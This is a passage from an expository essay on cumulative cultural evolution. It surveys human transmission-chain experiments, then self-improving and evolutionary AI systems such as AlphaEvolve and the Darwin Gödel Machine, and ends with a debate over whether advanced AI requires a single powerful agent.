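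Teaching clearly made baskets sturdier, probably because teachers could warn about weaknesses that show up only in use. It may also have increased the amount of rice the baskets carried. Six of the ten best final baskets came from teaching chains, and ten chains of each kind were too few to reliably detect a moderate advantage.

### Copying from a finished object

In the basket experiment, people working alone did as well as the chains, so it doesn't show that emulation can pass on something learners couldn't invent. Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017), in *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, tested whether emulation can do this by asking children aged four to six to build something as tall as possible from sticks and plasticine. Some first watched an adult build a tower on a tripod base, some saw only the finished tower, and some saw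 neither.

Children who had seen only the finished tower built towers averaging 28.6 cm, about as tall as those of children who had watched it being built (28.1 cm) and much taller than those of children who had seen nothing (17.8 cm). None of the 23 children who had seen nothing made a tripod. Three who had watched the building copied the tripod, as did one who had seen only the finished tower. Another child in that group added an extra level.

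So a finished object can convey a design that learners of that age don't come up with. But very few children copied it, none built higher than the adult's 46 cm tower, and the experiment stopped after one step of copying. The experiment also doesn't show that an individual adult couldn't invent the design, and adults have invented tripods in similar experiments.

### When teaching starts to matter

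People can see how a tower of sticks was made by looking at it. Lucas, Kings and colleagues (2020), in *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution*, compared a tool like this with one whose construction is harder to see. Their 624 participants made containers for marbles, either a boat folded from waterproof paper or a carrier made from 30 pipe cleaners. The fuzz on pipe cleaners makes it hard to see how they join. In a pilot study, people could reproduce a paper boat by inspecting it but needed the maker's help to reproduce a pipe-cleaner carrier accurately.

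Participants worked in chains of ten or made ten tools alone. Everyone in the chains had seven minutes of access to finished tools, to builders at work or to teachers. Paper boats improved equally however people learned. Pipe-cleaner carriers improved in every condition, but only the taught chains improved as fast as people working alone. After one session of teaching, the tenth person in a chain made a carrier about as good as the tenth carrier made by someone who had practised throughout.

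Teaching had only a modest advantage over other kinds of social learning. Taught chains improved faster than imitation chains but not clearly faster than emulation chains. The imitators were also at a disadvantage because the schedule let them see only part of the work of one of the two builders they watched. The evidence that teaching helped people preserve gains was more convincing. After a carrier had done very well, the next ones tended to do worse, but the drop was smaller in the taught chains.

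A simple calculation suggests why teaching should matter more for complicated tools. Suppose a tool works only if the learner gets every step right. The table gives the chance of success for different numbers of steps.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% increases success at a five-step tool by about a quarter, and at a hundred-step tool about sixtyfold. Learners who can notice and repair a bad step, perhaps through technical reasoning, will succeed more often than the rates in the table. They can also reduce the number of steps or make each one easier to copy, as happened to the patterns in Claidière and colleagues' baboon chains.

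### Knowing what is worth keeping

Some researchers think people are set apart by their explicit awareness of which information to keep and which to discard. They propose that people know how much they know and deliberately choose when to copy. Dunstone, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) tested this hypothesis in *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement*. Deliberate thinking relies on working memory, which holds information while someone is using it. Loading people's working memory should therefore impair accumulation if it depends on deliberate thinking.

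In their main task, 196 people looked for five rewards hidden in a grid of 25 squares. On each trial they saw five squares for one second, colored green if there was a reward and red if not, and then chose five squares. The best strategy was to repeat the green ones and replace the red ones with new guesses. In one block of trials, people also had to remember two numbers and which was in larger print. In the other block, they only had to compare two numbers after making their choices.

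Dunstone and colleagues simulated the chains after the experiment, in which no participant inherited another's results. If a simulated person found two rewards, for example, the next one received the score of a real participant who had been shown two. Over 40 generations, scores rose by similar amounts with and without the memory load, then levelled off below the maximum, at a slightly lower level with the load.

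The load did make copying less accurate. When the example stayed on the screen, people failed to repeat a green square about once in 12 trials without the load and once in 8 or 9 with it. They didn't get worse at avoiding red squares. These copying errors help explain why the chains stalled. A person who inherits four rewards has one guess left and 20 unexplored squares, so the chance of finding the fifth is 1 in 20. If people fail to repeat a known reward more often than that, the chain loses rewards more often than it gains them.

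But the load left people's explicit awareness largely intact. The colours showed everyone which squares to keep, so people hardly had to judge for themselves. When another 51 people compared patterns of dots and rated their confidence in each answer, the load had no measurable effect on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Remembering two numbers also leaves some working memory free. The experiment is therefore evidence that scores can accumulate with less working memory available, but not that they can accumulate without explicit awareness. Dunstone and colleagues present it mainly as a trial of the method.

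### Choosing whom to learn from

Learners may not need to judge each piece of information if they can choose a good teacher. Thompson and colleagues (2022) studied this with sorting problems. Individuals rarely discovered the complex algorithms for putting items in order, but selective social learning preserved those that someone did discover.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1% of people discover a good algorithm on their own, and 40% of those who learn from a user pick it up. If people choose their teachers at random, then apart from new discoveries the number of users falls by 60% each generation, and the algorithm never spreads beyond about 2% of the population. If everyone can find a user to learn from, about 40% of the next generation will have it, even though the learning is no more accurate.

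Learners still need some sign of who is doing well. But a sorting algorithm is a way of solving problems rather than an object, so the result also suggests that culture can preserve mental skills, perhaps including those involved in learning from others.

### How learning skills might evolve culturally

Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, propose that they are. Their account starts with ancestors who, like many animals, could learn from others which places and objects were worth exploring. It then has five steps:

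1. Children learn skills from their parents. Families with better skills have more children, who learn the same skills, so these spread without anyone deliberately choosing a model.
2. Children also learn where to direct their attention, by following their parents' gaze. Families who attend to more useful models have more children.
3. People begin to use explicit rules, such as learning to make tools from whoever makes the most symmetrical ones. Parents pass these rules on, and the better rules spread in the same slow way.
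4. Learners can now find the best models, including people outside their family. Small improvements spread because they attract learners, and they no longer have to wait for differences in family size.
5. The skills of cultural learning, including imitation and mindreading (working out what others think and want), spread and improve in this way too.

The first step may be happening among bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia. Some wear sponges on their beaks to probe the sea floor for food. Daughters seem to learn this from their mothers, and mothers who use sponges have more offspring. For the second step, Birch and Heyes cite evidence that three- and four-year-olds prefer to learn from an adult whom other people have been watching.

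The third step matters because following a parent's gaze is a poor way to find the best toolmaker in a group of 60 or more. Birch and Heyes suspect that the deliberate thinking this step requires existed by about 700,000 years ago. The step resembles the explicit awareness hypothesis but requires less of learners, who only have to judge whom to copy. They can then copy a small improvement without noticing that it is an improvement.

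A better technique can spread much faster by attracting learners than by giving its users more children. Suppose 1% of people have the technique. If they have 10% more children because of it, and all their children learn it, the technique takes about 48 generations to reach half the population, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. If each of them instead attracts three times as many learners as someone without the technique, it takes a little over four generations.

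Birch and Heyes think children can build up imitation from simpler kinds of learning, so they don't already need to be able to imitate in order to learn it. To imitate a facial expression, for example, a child has to connect how a movement feels with how it looks. Children can learn this connection when adults copy their movements or when they see themselves in a mirror. Groups that are better at imitation should have better skills and cooperate more, which attracts families from elsewhere. The newcomers' children then learn to imitate better too.

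This last part is the weakest. Parents who move to where people look healthiest might be responding to good hunting or clean water, which are poor evidence of how well people imitate. The order of the steps is also a problem, because step 4 requires accurate copying of small improvements, but specialised imitation arrives only in step 5. Birch and Heyes say that children can copy their parents accurately because they spend years with them, but this helps less with an unrelated expert. The basket and paper-boat experiments make the order somewhat more plausible, since fairly simple tools can improve without imitation.

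The account still relies on genetic change. Birch and Heyes accept that evolution gave people larger brains, longer childhoods, better working memory and more self-control, and perhaps made infants attend more to faces and voices. They deny that people needed further genetic changes specifically for cultural learning. They defend this as a plausible hypothesis that deserves testing and don't claim to have established it.

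Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) make a similar case for teaching in *The cultural evolution of teaching*. They argue that children have no evolved instinct for teaching and learn to teach by taking part in it, using general abilities such as learning from rewards. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* suggests that if much of what we call intelligence is itself a product of cultural evolution, the main dispute over whether culture advances through intelligence or imitation may rest on a false choice.

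### Genes and culture together

The more common view is that genes and culture changed together. Dairy farming is the standard example. It favoured genes for digesting milk, which made more dairy farming worthwhile. Brains could have evolved in a similar way. A larger brain can hold more learned knowledge, so it is more useful when there is more to learn. People with larger brains can then add to that knowledge.

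Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) simulated this idea in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. When most of the simulated individuals already learned socially, larger brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions, provided copying was more than 85% accurate. When most began as individual learners, which they consider more plausible, copying had to be nearly perfect for this to happen. Social learning has to be very accurate to be beneficial in a population with little to copy. They acknowledge that their assumptions may disfavour social learning and so exaggerate this obstacle.

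These thresholds are consistent with the basket results. The simulation models when natural selection would first favour brains that rely on social learning. The basket makers had already evolved the abilities they needed, and they could work out for themselves whatever they failed to copy.

Both accounts could be partly right. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* suggests that the traits that first made copying more accurate, such as shared attention, social tolerance and language, evolved genetically or together with culture, and that later ones, including teaching and the simplification of difficult steps, evolved culturally. This division is reasonable because teaching practices differ so much between societies and have sometimes changed faster than genes could. In many hunter-gatherer societies, adults teach by letting children watch, perhaps slowing down their movements. Compulsory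 schooling emerged only in response to the Industrial Revolution.

### A product that becomes a requirement

On either account, capable learners can be both a result of cumulative culture and a requirement for more of it. This isn't circular if the ability and the technology develop in turn. Suppose a community has carrying baskets that anyone can copy by examining a finished one. The baskets improve until they contain twists and joins that nobody can see from the outside. Help from a maker once saved learners little effort, but now they can't make a good basket without it. People who teach, or who learn well from teachers, can then keep designs that would previously have disappeared, and those designs can become more complicated.

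*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reaches much the same conclusion from its own experiment, in which teaching helped only with the most complex knots. It proposes that a rudimentary cumulative culture came first and either favoured the genetic evolution of teaching or allowed teaching to improve culturally. The pipe-cleaner results fit this sequence, but they come from adults who had been taught all their lives, so they show the conditions under which teaching is useful today and do not show when it began.

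The learning abilities may also belong partly to the group. In a simulation described in *The transition from animal to human culture*, a group's institutions improved over time even though the socially learned traditions that made them up did not. Similarly, a guild that makes every apprentice work under three masters could preserve a craft even if no single apprentice copies it very well.

It is less clear whether culture can supply everything that later stages require. Derex suggests that open-ended culture may depend on setting new goals, combining ideas in a structured way and reasoning by analogy. People can learn particular goals and analogies from others. We can't tell from the experiments on baskets, boats and towers whether people can also learn the underlying abilities, because the experimenters set the goal and every participant already had those abilities.

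## Have artificial populations accumulated improvements?

Researchers can choose which abilities an artificial learner starts with, whereas they can't remove a human volunteer's ability to copy or plan. They can also run the same population with and without copying. Several artificial populations have improved over many rounds. In each case, the question is how much of the improvement came from the population's procedure, such as keeping good results, and how much came from abilities the learners already had.

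### Simulated farmers

In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) simulated communities that could live by gathering wild food or farming. Nobody told the agents how to farm. They used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a program gets a numerical reward after each action and adjusts itself to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

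The agents live on a grid of 900 squares with water in the middle. Three plants grow there:

- A crop gives the largest reward, but it is uncommon.
- A weed gives no reward and crowds out the crop.
- A wild plant comes up at random and gives a small reward.

An agent sees only the squares near it. At each step it can move, pick up water or a seed, drop what it is carrying, harvest a plant, or protect the squares around it. Harvesting a weed brings a small penalty and no reward, but it makes room for the crop. A year lasts 40 steps, half of them summer and half winter. After about 25 years the world resets, but the agents keep what they have learned. Each simulation repeats this a million times.

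A farmer has to work now for a harvest that comes much later, so it matters how much the agents care about later rewards. The discount factor, γ, controls this. An agent learns to maximise

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward it gets now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.999, a reward one year away counts for 96% of its value. If γ is 0.99 it counts for 67%, and if γ is 0.9 it counts for only 1.5%, which would make planting a seed almost pointless.

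Groups of four agents with a γ of 0.999 began by gathering. When wild food was scarce, they gradually discovered farming, and after about 500,000 repetitions they did little else. They pulled up weeds in summer, spread seeds and water in winter, and moved around much less. When wild food was plentiful, agents with the same γ kept gathering, although farming would have earned them more. Agents with a low γ didn't take up farming even when wild food was scarce. Agents that had taken up farming when wild food was scarce kept farming after the wild plants came back.

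Farming failed in groups of more than about five agents. Hamon and colleagues blame cheaters, which ate the crop without tending it, so that tending it was no longer worthwhile. They then let any agent whose total reward passed a threshold produce a clone with the same trained network, and removed any agent whose reward fell too low. With these changes, farming survived in larger groups, and the population grew to 32, the most the researchers' computers could handle.

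It isn't obvious why cloning solved the problem. A cheater among farmers gets the crop without the work, so it should gain at least as much as they do and produce at least as many clones. Perhaps communities stopped growing whenever cheating became common, because there was less to eat. The researchers could check this by starting with a community of farmers, adding one cheater and counting its descendants.

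Hamon and colleagues conclude that populations like theirs can produce and spread innovations "in the absence of sophisticated cognition". This is fair if it means that the agents had no language, instruction or built-in theory of plants. But each agent is a transformer, the general kind of neural network behind today's language models, and it bases each action on a record of what it has recently seen, done and earned. Small groups discovered farming through individual learning alone, and they had more than 12 million simulated years to do so. The agents also had to give weight to distant rewards, which is part of what a person needs to hunt caribou in autumn for a winter parka.

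Each clone receives its parent's entire network, as does each new agent in Yaman and colleagues' simulation. The copying was better than any human copying because it included the parent's responses to situations in which nobody had seen it act.

The individual learners invented farming, and cloning spread it and kept it going in larger groups. Since small groups had farmed without copying, the simulation shows cumulative culture in the weak sense at most. Adding errors to the cloned networks would show how accurate the copying has to be, and replacing the transformers with simpler learners would show how capable learners must be to discover farming.

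### Circuits that nobody designed

An older simulation has no learners. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004; journal version 2006), Arthur and Polak had a computer build logic circuits by wiring parts together at random. Arthur (2016) later summarised the procedure as starting with some elements, combining them, keeping any useful combination as a unit, and adding that unit to the stock of elements.

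The program usually started with a NAND gate as its only part, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. At each step it chose up to 12 parts from its stock and connected them at random. It then compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. The program kept the new circuit if it came closer to one of these functions than any existing circuit, or if it did the same job with fewer parts. It also put the better circuit into every larger circuit that had used the old one.

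Within 250,000 steps, the program had built circuits that add two 4-bit (four-digit binary) numbers. With a shorter list of functions, chosen because they are useful for addition, it built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and more than 10^177,554 functions have that many inputs and outputs, so random wiring would never have produced it directly.

The program succeeded because simpler circuits on the list were worth keeping for their own sake. One was the full adder, which adds two digits and a carried digit. There are only 65,536 functions with as many inputs and outputs as a full adder, compared with about 280 trillion for a 2-bit adder. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list, the program failed to build even a 2-bit adder in a million steps, although it still rewarded partial successes, such as a circuit that got two of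 the three output digits right.

Arthur and Polak's program is the best evidence so far that complex designs can accumulate without individual learning. The variants were random, and no part of the program understood addition, but Arthur and Polak used their own understanding of it to choose the intermediate goals. In human history, such goals might come from everyday needs. For example, cord is useful for tying up bundles long before anyone thinks of backing a bow with it.

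The circuits also had two advantages that bows lack. The program checked a circuit's output for every possible input, so it never mistook a bad circuit for a good one. A circuit also does the same thing in any combination, whereas a strip of sinew that improves one bow may do little for another made of different wood. Arthur and Polak got worse results when they replaced the goals on their list with random functions, which don't break down neatly into simpler ones.

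### Language models as a source of variants

Random wiring becomes hopeless when useful changes are rare. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, gets its changes from large language models, which are neural networks trained on a vast amount of text and able to write computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A person provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
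2. The system takes a parent program from an archive, with some other programs for inspiration, and shows them to a language model together with their scores.
3. The language model proposes changes to the parent.
4. The scoring program runs the new version.
5. The new version goes into the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a later paper on the system, likens the loop to natural selection. The archive's design draws on one method that keeps the best program of each kind and another that keeps several separate populations, so the search is less likely to settle on one approach too early. Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups of people probably benefited in a similar way.

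The language model doesn't change during the search. Each request to it is like a new participant in a transmission chain, and anything that accumulates is stored in the archive.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, called matrices. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The method also works on matrices made of smaller matrices, so the reduction compounds with size. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices take about 10% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Google has also used it to improve scheduling in its data centres and speed up the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve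 runs on.

In the matrix case, AlphaEvolve started from a standard search program and improved it through 15 changes until the program found the new method. Some changes added random noise, which helps a search get away from poor solutions. Others penalised answers that were far from whole or half numbers. Programmers would recognise these as sensible ideas, so this is guided variation. The guidance came mostly from a model that had learned from people's writing, but some came from the researchers, who had asked for nearly whole numbers in their instructions.

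### Better models or more attempts?

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve performs better with a better underlying language model. Its predecessor, FunSearch, gained nothing from larger models. FunSearch used millions of proposals from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. At first sight, better models reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of about a thousand.

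But the two systems differ in other ways. FunSearch changed functions of 10 to 20 lines and showed the model only earlier solutions. AlphaEvolve changes programs of up to several hundred lines and gives the model much more information. A more capable model may have had little to add to a 20-line function. Running both systems on the same problems with the same models would separate the effect of the model from that of the loop.

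An open system, CodeEvolve, offers some evidence that a good loop doesn't need the best model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and that it also did well for its cost with models anyone can download. The two systems differ in both loop and model, though, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of a weaker model's disadvantage the loop made up for.

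People also contribute a good deal by deciding what counts as a good solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked over many months to steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. They had to discover constraints they had not thought to write down and find ways of scoring that rewarded what they wanted.

### How much do these searches accumulate?

You can't tell from a final score whether a program improved step by step or a language model guessed well once. To find out, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 searches by four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The searches, each 100 rounds long, covered 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming and used five language models.

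The best program was usually only a few generations removed from the starting program, with a median of six on the mathematical problems and four on the programming problems. Most of the other rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. Some improvements can still accumulate over so few generations, and the wheel chains had only five people each, but 100 rounds of search clearly did not produce 100 successive improvements.

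The searches also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines that the same search had deleted earlier. Some of this may have been useful, as when somebody returns to an old design after a failed experiment. But a model that is given only a few earlier programs lacks a full record of what the search has tried, so it may propose the same thing again.

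The most common changes adjusted numbers in the program, but these were less likely to raise the score than changes to the program's structure, changes that made it faster, or the use of an outside code library. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones. So the archive and the selection of parents may sometimes add little to what a language model achieves by making many attempts.

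Selection can also favour solutions that fit the tests used to choose them but do worse on new cases. Pelleriti and colleagues tested the winning programs from the programming problems on cases that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had produced programs that were overfitted to the original tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, one system's program gained 1,606 rating points on the new cases, while another's lost 1,610 even though its score had risen during the search.

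### A program that edits itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of loop to the program that proposes the changes. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools, such as a way to open and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to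 the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had gained a tool that replaces part of a file instead of the whole file. They had also begun to make several attempts at a task and let a model choose the best, so some of the improvement came from doing more work on each task.

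Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, however good its descendants had become. This version improved at first and then levelled off, which suggests that better agents were also better at making further improvements. In the full system, agents from earlier rounds helped to produce later ones, as when people use a new tool to make the next one.

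The other version had no archive and always built on the latest agent that could still edit code. It also did worse than the full system, because one bad change made later improvements harder. But this version lacked selection as well as an archive. It kept the latest agent even if its parent had scored higher, like a bowyer who makes a single copy and passes it on. Always building on the best agent so far would better test whether the archive matters.

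There is some direct evidence that keeping lower-scoring agents can help. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, an agent scored lower than its parent but went on to have better descendants. A rule that kept only the best agent would have discarded both. Small dips in score may be noise, though, because the system tested most agents on no more than 60 tasks. For an agent that solves 40% of tasks, a score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

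Zhang and colleagues also ran the first agent and the best one with other language models. The table shows how many of the SWE-bench tasks each combination solved.

| Language model | With the original code | With the evolved code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved code helped all three models, by 10 to about 40 percentage points depending on the model, so the loop had produced something that other learners could inherit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, did worst of the three with the original code and best with the evolved code, so poor tools may hide how capable an individual is.

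Each language model also limits what the code around it can achieve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A better editing tool lets a model use abilities it already has, but probably doesn't give it new ones. In this experiment, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents in the archive, and the agents couldn't change them.

Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descent, not just the agent's own score. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

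### Evolving the rules for sharing

In all these systems, the designers decided in advance what members of the population would see of one another's work. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) instead let the rules for sharing evolve. Earlier studies, such as Derex and Boyd's on partly connected groups, had mostly varied who could share with whom and when. Colas and colleagues, who include Maxime Derex of the wheel experiments, also let the rules depend on what each agent knew.

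The agents play a game in which they combine elements to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. They begin with four elements and can eventually make hundreds. After each round, a short program called a transmission protocol determines which agents hear about which past attempts, both successes and failures. An agent that hears of a combination can use the elements in it for one round, but keeps only the elements it makes itself. The group's score is the number of different elements that at least one member has made.

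A language model wrote the protocols, and the researchers scored each one by simulating groups of ten agents for 150 rounds. They started from five simple protocols, including no sharing, sharing within fixed pairs and sharing at random with everyone. Groups using these protocols made 66 to 70 elements, so sharing at random hardly helped, much as Rogers's paradox would suggest. In five separate 200-step searches, the best protocols beat the best simple one by 33% on average and by 37% at most.

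To find out why, the researchers kept the timing, amount of sharing and choice of partners from the most successful protocols, but had each agent send randomly chosen memories. The average score dropped from 88 to 67, about the same as with no sharing. The pattern of contact gave the agents no advantage by itself, so the benefit depended on which memories they shared.

The best protocols passed on rare elements and recipes that the recipient could use. Some divided the agents into specialised groups that later exchanged their discoveries. Across about 1,000 other protocols, sharing recent discoveries was the strongest predictor of a good score. Favouring successes over failures was unrelated to score. This qualifies the usual argument for selective copying, because a successful recipe is of little use to someone who already knows it.

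One of the best protocols sent agents warnings about failed combinations that they had the elements to repeat. But protocols that sent more of these warnings tended to score lower. The warnings may have taken space from useful recipes, since no agent could take in more than 20 memories per round.

The main agents were fairly capable, with good estimates of which combinations would work and how many other elements each element could help to make. But the best protocols also raised scores by 18% among agents that chose combinations at random and by 16% among agents run by a language model. So the benefit of a good protocol didn't depend on capable members, and it remained when the members could reason about the game.

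Much of the improvement also came from the language model that wrote the protocols. In another five searches, the model wrote every protocol with only the five simple ones as examples and never built on its own earlier work. The best protocols from all ten searches, with and without accumulation, scored between 85 and 97. Picking the best of 200 separate attempts was therefore enough to beat the simple protocols by at least 21%. However, building on earlier protocols led to programs less like those the model wrote from the simple examples alone.

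A protocol in this game has access to every agent's memory, including a record of exactly what each one has made. In a human group, someone would first have to find out who knows what. Colas and colleagues have not yet tried the protocols on people, who might also forget what they hear or keep a good recipe to themselves.

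## Does advanced AI require a single powerful learning agent?

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved programs over many rounds while the language models inside them stayed the same. Results like these and the history of human technology have led some researchers to expect that advanced AI will come from many limited systems that build on one another's work. The alternative is a single powerful learning agent, one AI system whose own learning and reasoning produce the advanced capability. "Advanced" here roughly means artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people can routinely do.

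Discussions of this often mix up three questions:

1. Could a population of limited systems reach advanced capability at all?
2. Is that likelier or cheaper than building one powerful system?
3. Could one powerful system get there alone?

Cumulative culture is mainly evidence about whether a population could reach advanced capability. It is weak evidence about which approach AI companies will find cheapest, or about what one machine could do if it weren't limited to a human lifespan and a human-sized brain.

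### The argument from human culture

The argument runs as follows:

1. Human technology outgrew what any individual could invent, through copying and selection.
2. AI systems can also copy, vary and select.
3. So a population of AI systems can outgrow the abilities of its members.
4. So advanced AI need not be one powerful learner.

Human technology grew beyond what any one person could invent, but copying and selection were only part of the cause. The people who made bows and kayaks could also reason about wood and skin, plan ahead and judge whether a change had helped. Every population that has produced advanced technology consisted of people with these abilities. Human history therefore shows what copying and selection can add to capable learners, but much less about what they can do for weak ones.

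AI systems can copy, vary and select, as AlphaEvolve does with the programs in its archive. But a population can do better than its members could alone and still make only limited progress. Pigeons in transmission chains found shorter routes than lone pigeons did, but they would not have produced a map however many generations followed.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that the members are good enough at the task. They have to produce a useful change now and then, keep what they inherit, and have some way to tell better results from worse ones. That premise is plausible for programming, where language models write sensible changes and a computer can test them. It is less certain for a job like running a company, where nobody can quickly score a decision.

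### General ability without a general agent

Drexler (2019) proposed an early version of distributed AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He objected that studies of very advanced AI usually imagine a system that serves as the mind of a rational agent. He preferred to start from how people make AI systems, which is through research and development.

Drexler's slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) describe research and development as a collection of tasks that people can automate one at a time. The resulting systems speed up the development of further systems, until AI can provide a service for any task someone wants done. For example, a hospital that needed a program to read a new kind of scan could order one, and separate services would gather the data, train candidate programs and test them. The general ability would belong to the whole process of developing services,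 and no single service would need it.

A system of AI services avoids the need for a powerful learner only if none of the services has to be one, and a service that can design a good learning system for any task seems fairly powerful itself.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although large language models had taken the technology far from anything he had anticipated. Both judgements seem fair. Companies do sell AI as services, but a service with a narrow job may now contain a language model with broad abilities, since the same model can often translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form.

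Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed the idea further. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general capability may first appear in a group of AI agents with complementary skills, none of which is general. They call this patchwork AGI. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as searching the web or running a program, as well as producing text.)

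In one example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A divides up the work, agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, and agent D runs code to find trends. Agent A then writes the summary. The group can produce a report that none of the four could produce alone.

This is a division of labour, though, not yet cumulative culture. The agents combine skills they already have and needn't pass on any improvements to the next group. They depend on one another partly because each has different tools. If agent A could search, read filings and run code, it might write the report alone. Agent A also has to split up the job sensibly and notice when the pieces don't fit, so the hardest part of the work may still fall to one capable agent. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could also form without a central coordinator, with agents finding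 and borrowing one another's skills directly.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the boldest version of this argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, where they call the idea of one titanic, self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains. They cite the growth of primate groups, then language, which let knowledge build up without anyone having to reconstruct all of it, and then writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

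The scribe is a good example of someone who doesn't understand the system he works in, but he had spent years learning to write and calculate, and a much less capable learner could not have done his job. Human brains and culture also probably changed together, so the history is less one-sided than Evans and colleagues suggest.

### Which route is cheaper?

Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect many agents. The most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialised agents and for systems that send each task to a suitable one.

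Suppose a powerful model costs $1 per task, and a small one costs 1 cent and can do 90 tasks out of 100. Using the powerful model for all 100 tasks costs $100. Trying the small model first on every task and passing its failures to the powerful one costs $11. The saving is a reason to use many models, but a powerful one is still needed for the ten tasks the small one can't do.

A population of small models could also take over the hard tasks if repeated attempts sometimes succeeded. At these prices, the small model is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than once in 100 tries and recognising a success costs nothing. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, each success costs $10 and the powerful model is much cheaper. The answer will therefore vary by task and change whenever a company releases a better or cheaper model.

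Coordination also takes resources. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people and need fewer layers of management, since one coordinator could in principle deal with every agent directly. Common standards for communication and tool use make agents easier to connect. But if agents remain expensive to put to work, they will have few connections, and general capability will emerge from the network more slowly.

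None of this evidence comes from cumulative culture. AI companies may have something like a choice between building many ordinary learners and building one far more powerful learner. Inuit bowyers had no such choice, because they couldn't replace a village of ordinary craftsmen with one whose brain was a hundred times larger.

### Could one system do the work of a civilisation?

*Comments on "Takeoff Speeds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021)* records an argument between two AI safety researchers about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky relies heavily on a comparison with chimpanzees, which he says have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains were general enough to build nuclear power plants. He concludes that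 a fairly small change in the design of a mind can produce a huge range of new abilities.

In the comments, Matthew Barnett attributes the same difference to culture. A species can go a long time without accumulating any culture, but once it can accumulate a little, its technology soon takes off. Humans crossed that threshold and chimpanzees didn't. An AI that was slightly better than people at accumulating culture would have no such threshold to cross, so Barnett expects it to join the human economy, like a brilliant professor whom anyone could copy. He grants that intelligence matters too, since ants could never reach the moon, however powerful their culture.

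Comparing people with chimpanzees can't show which of these explanations is right, because people are better at both reasoning and accumulating culture. Yudkowsky also gives culture some credit. He accepts that people needed additional mental techniques to get from handaxes to power plants, and that these techniques spread quickly because they didn't require new brains.

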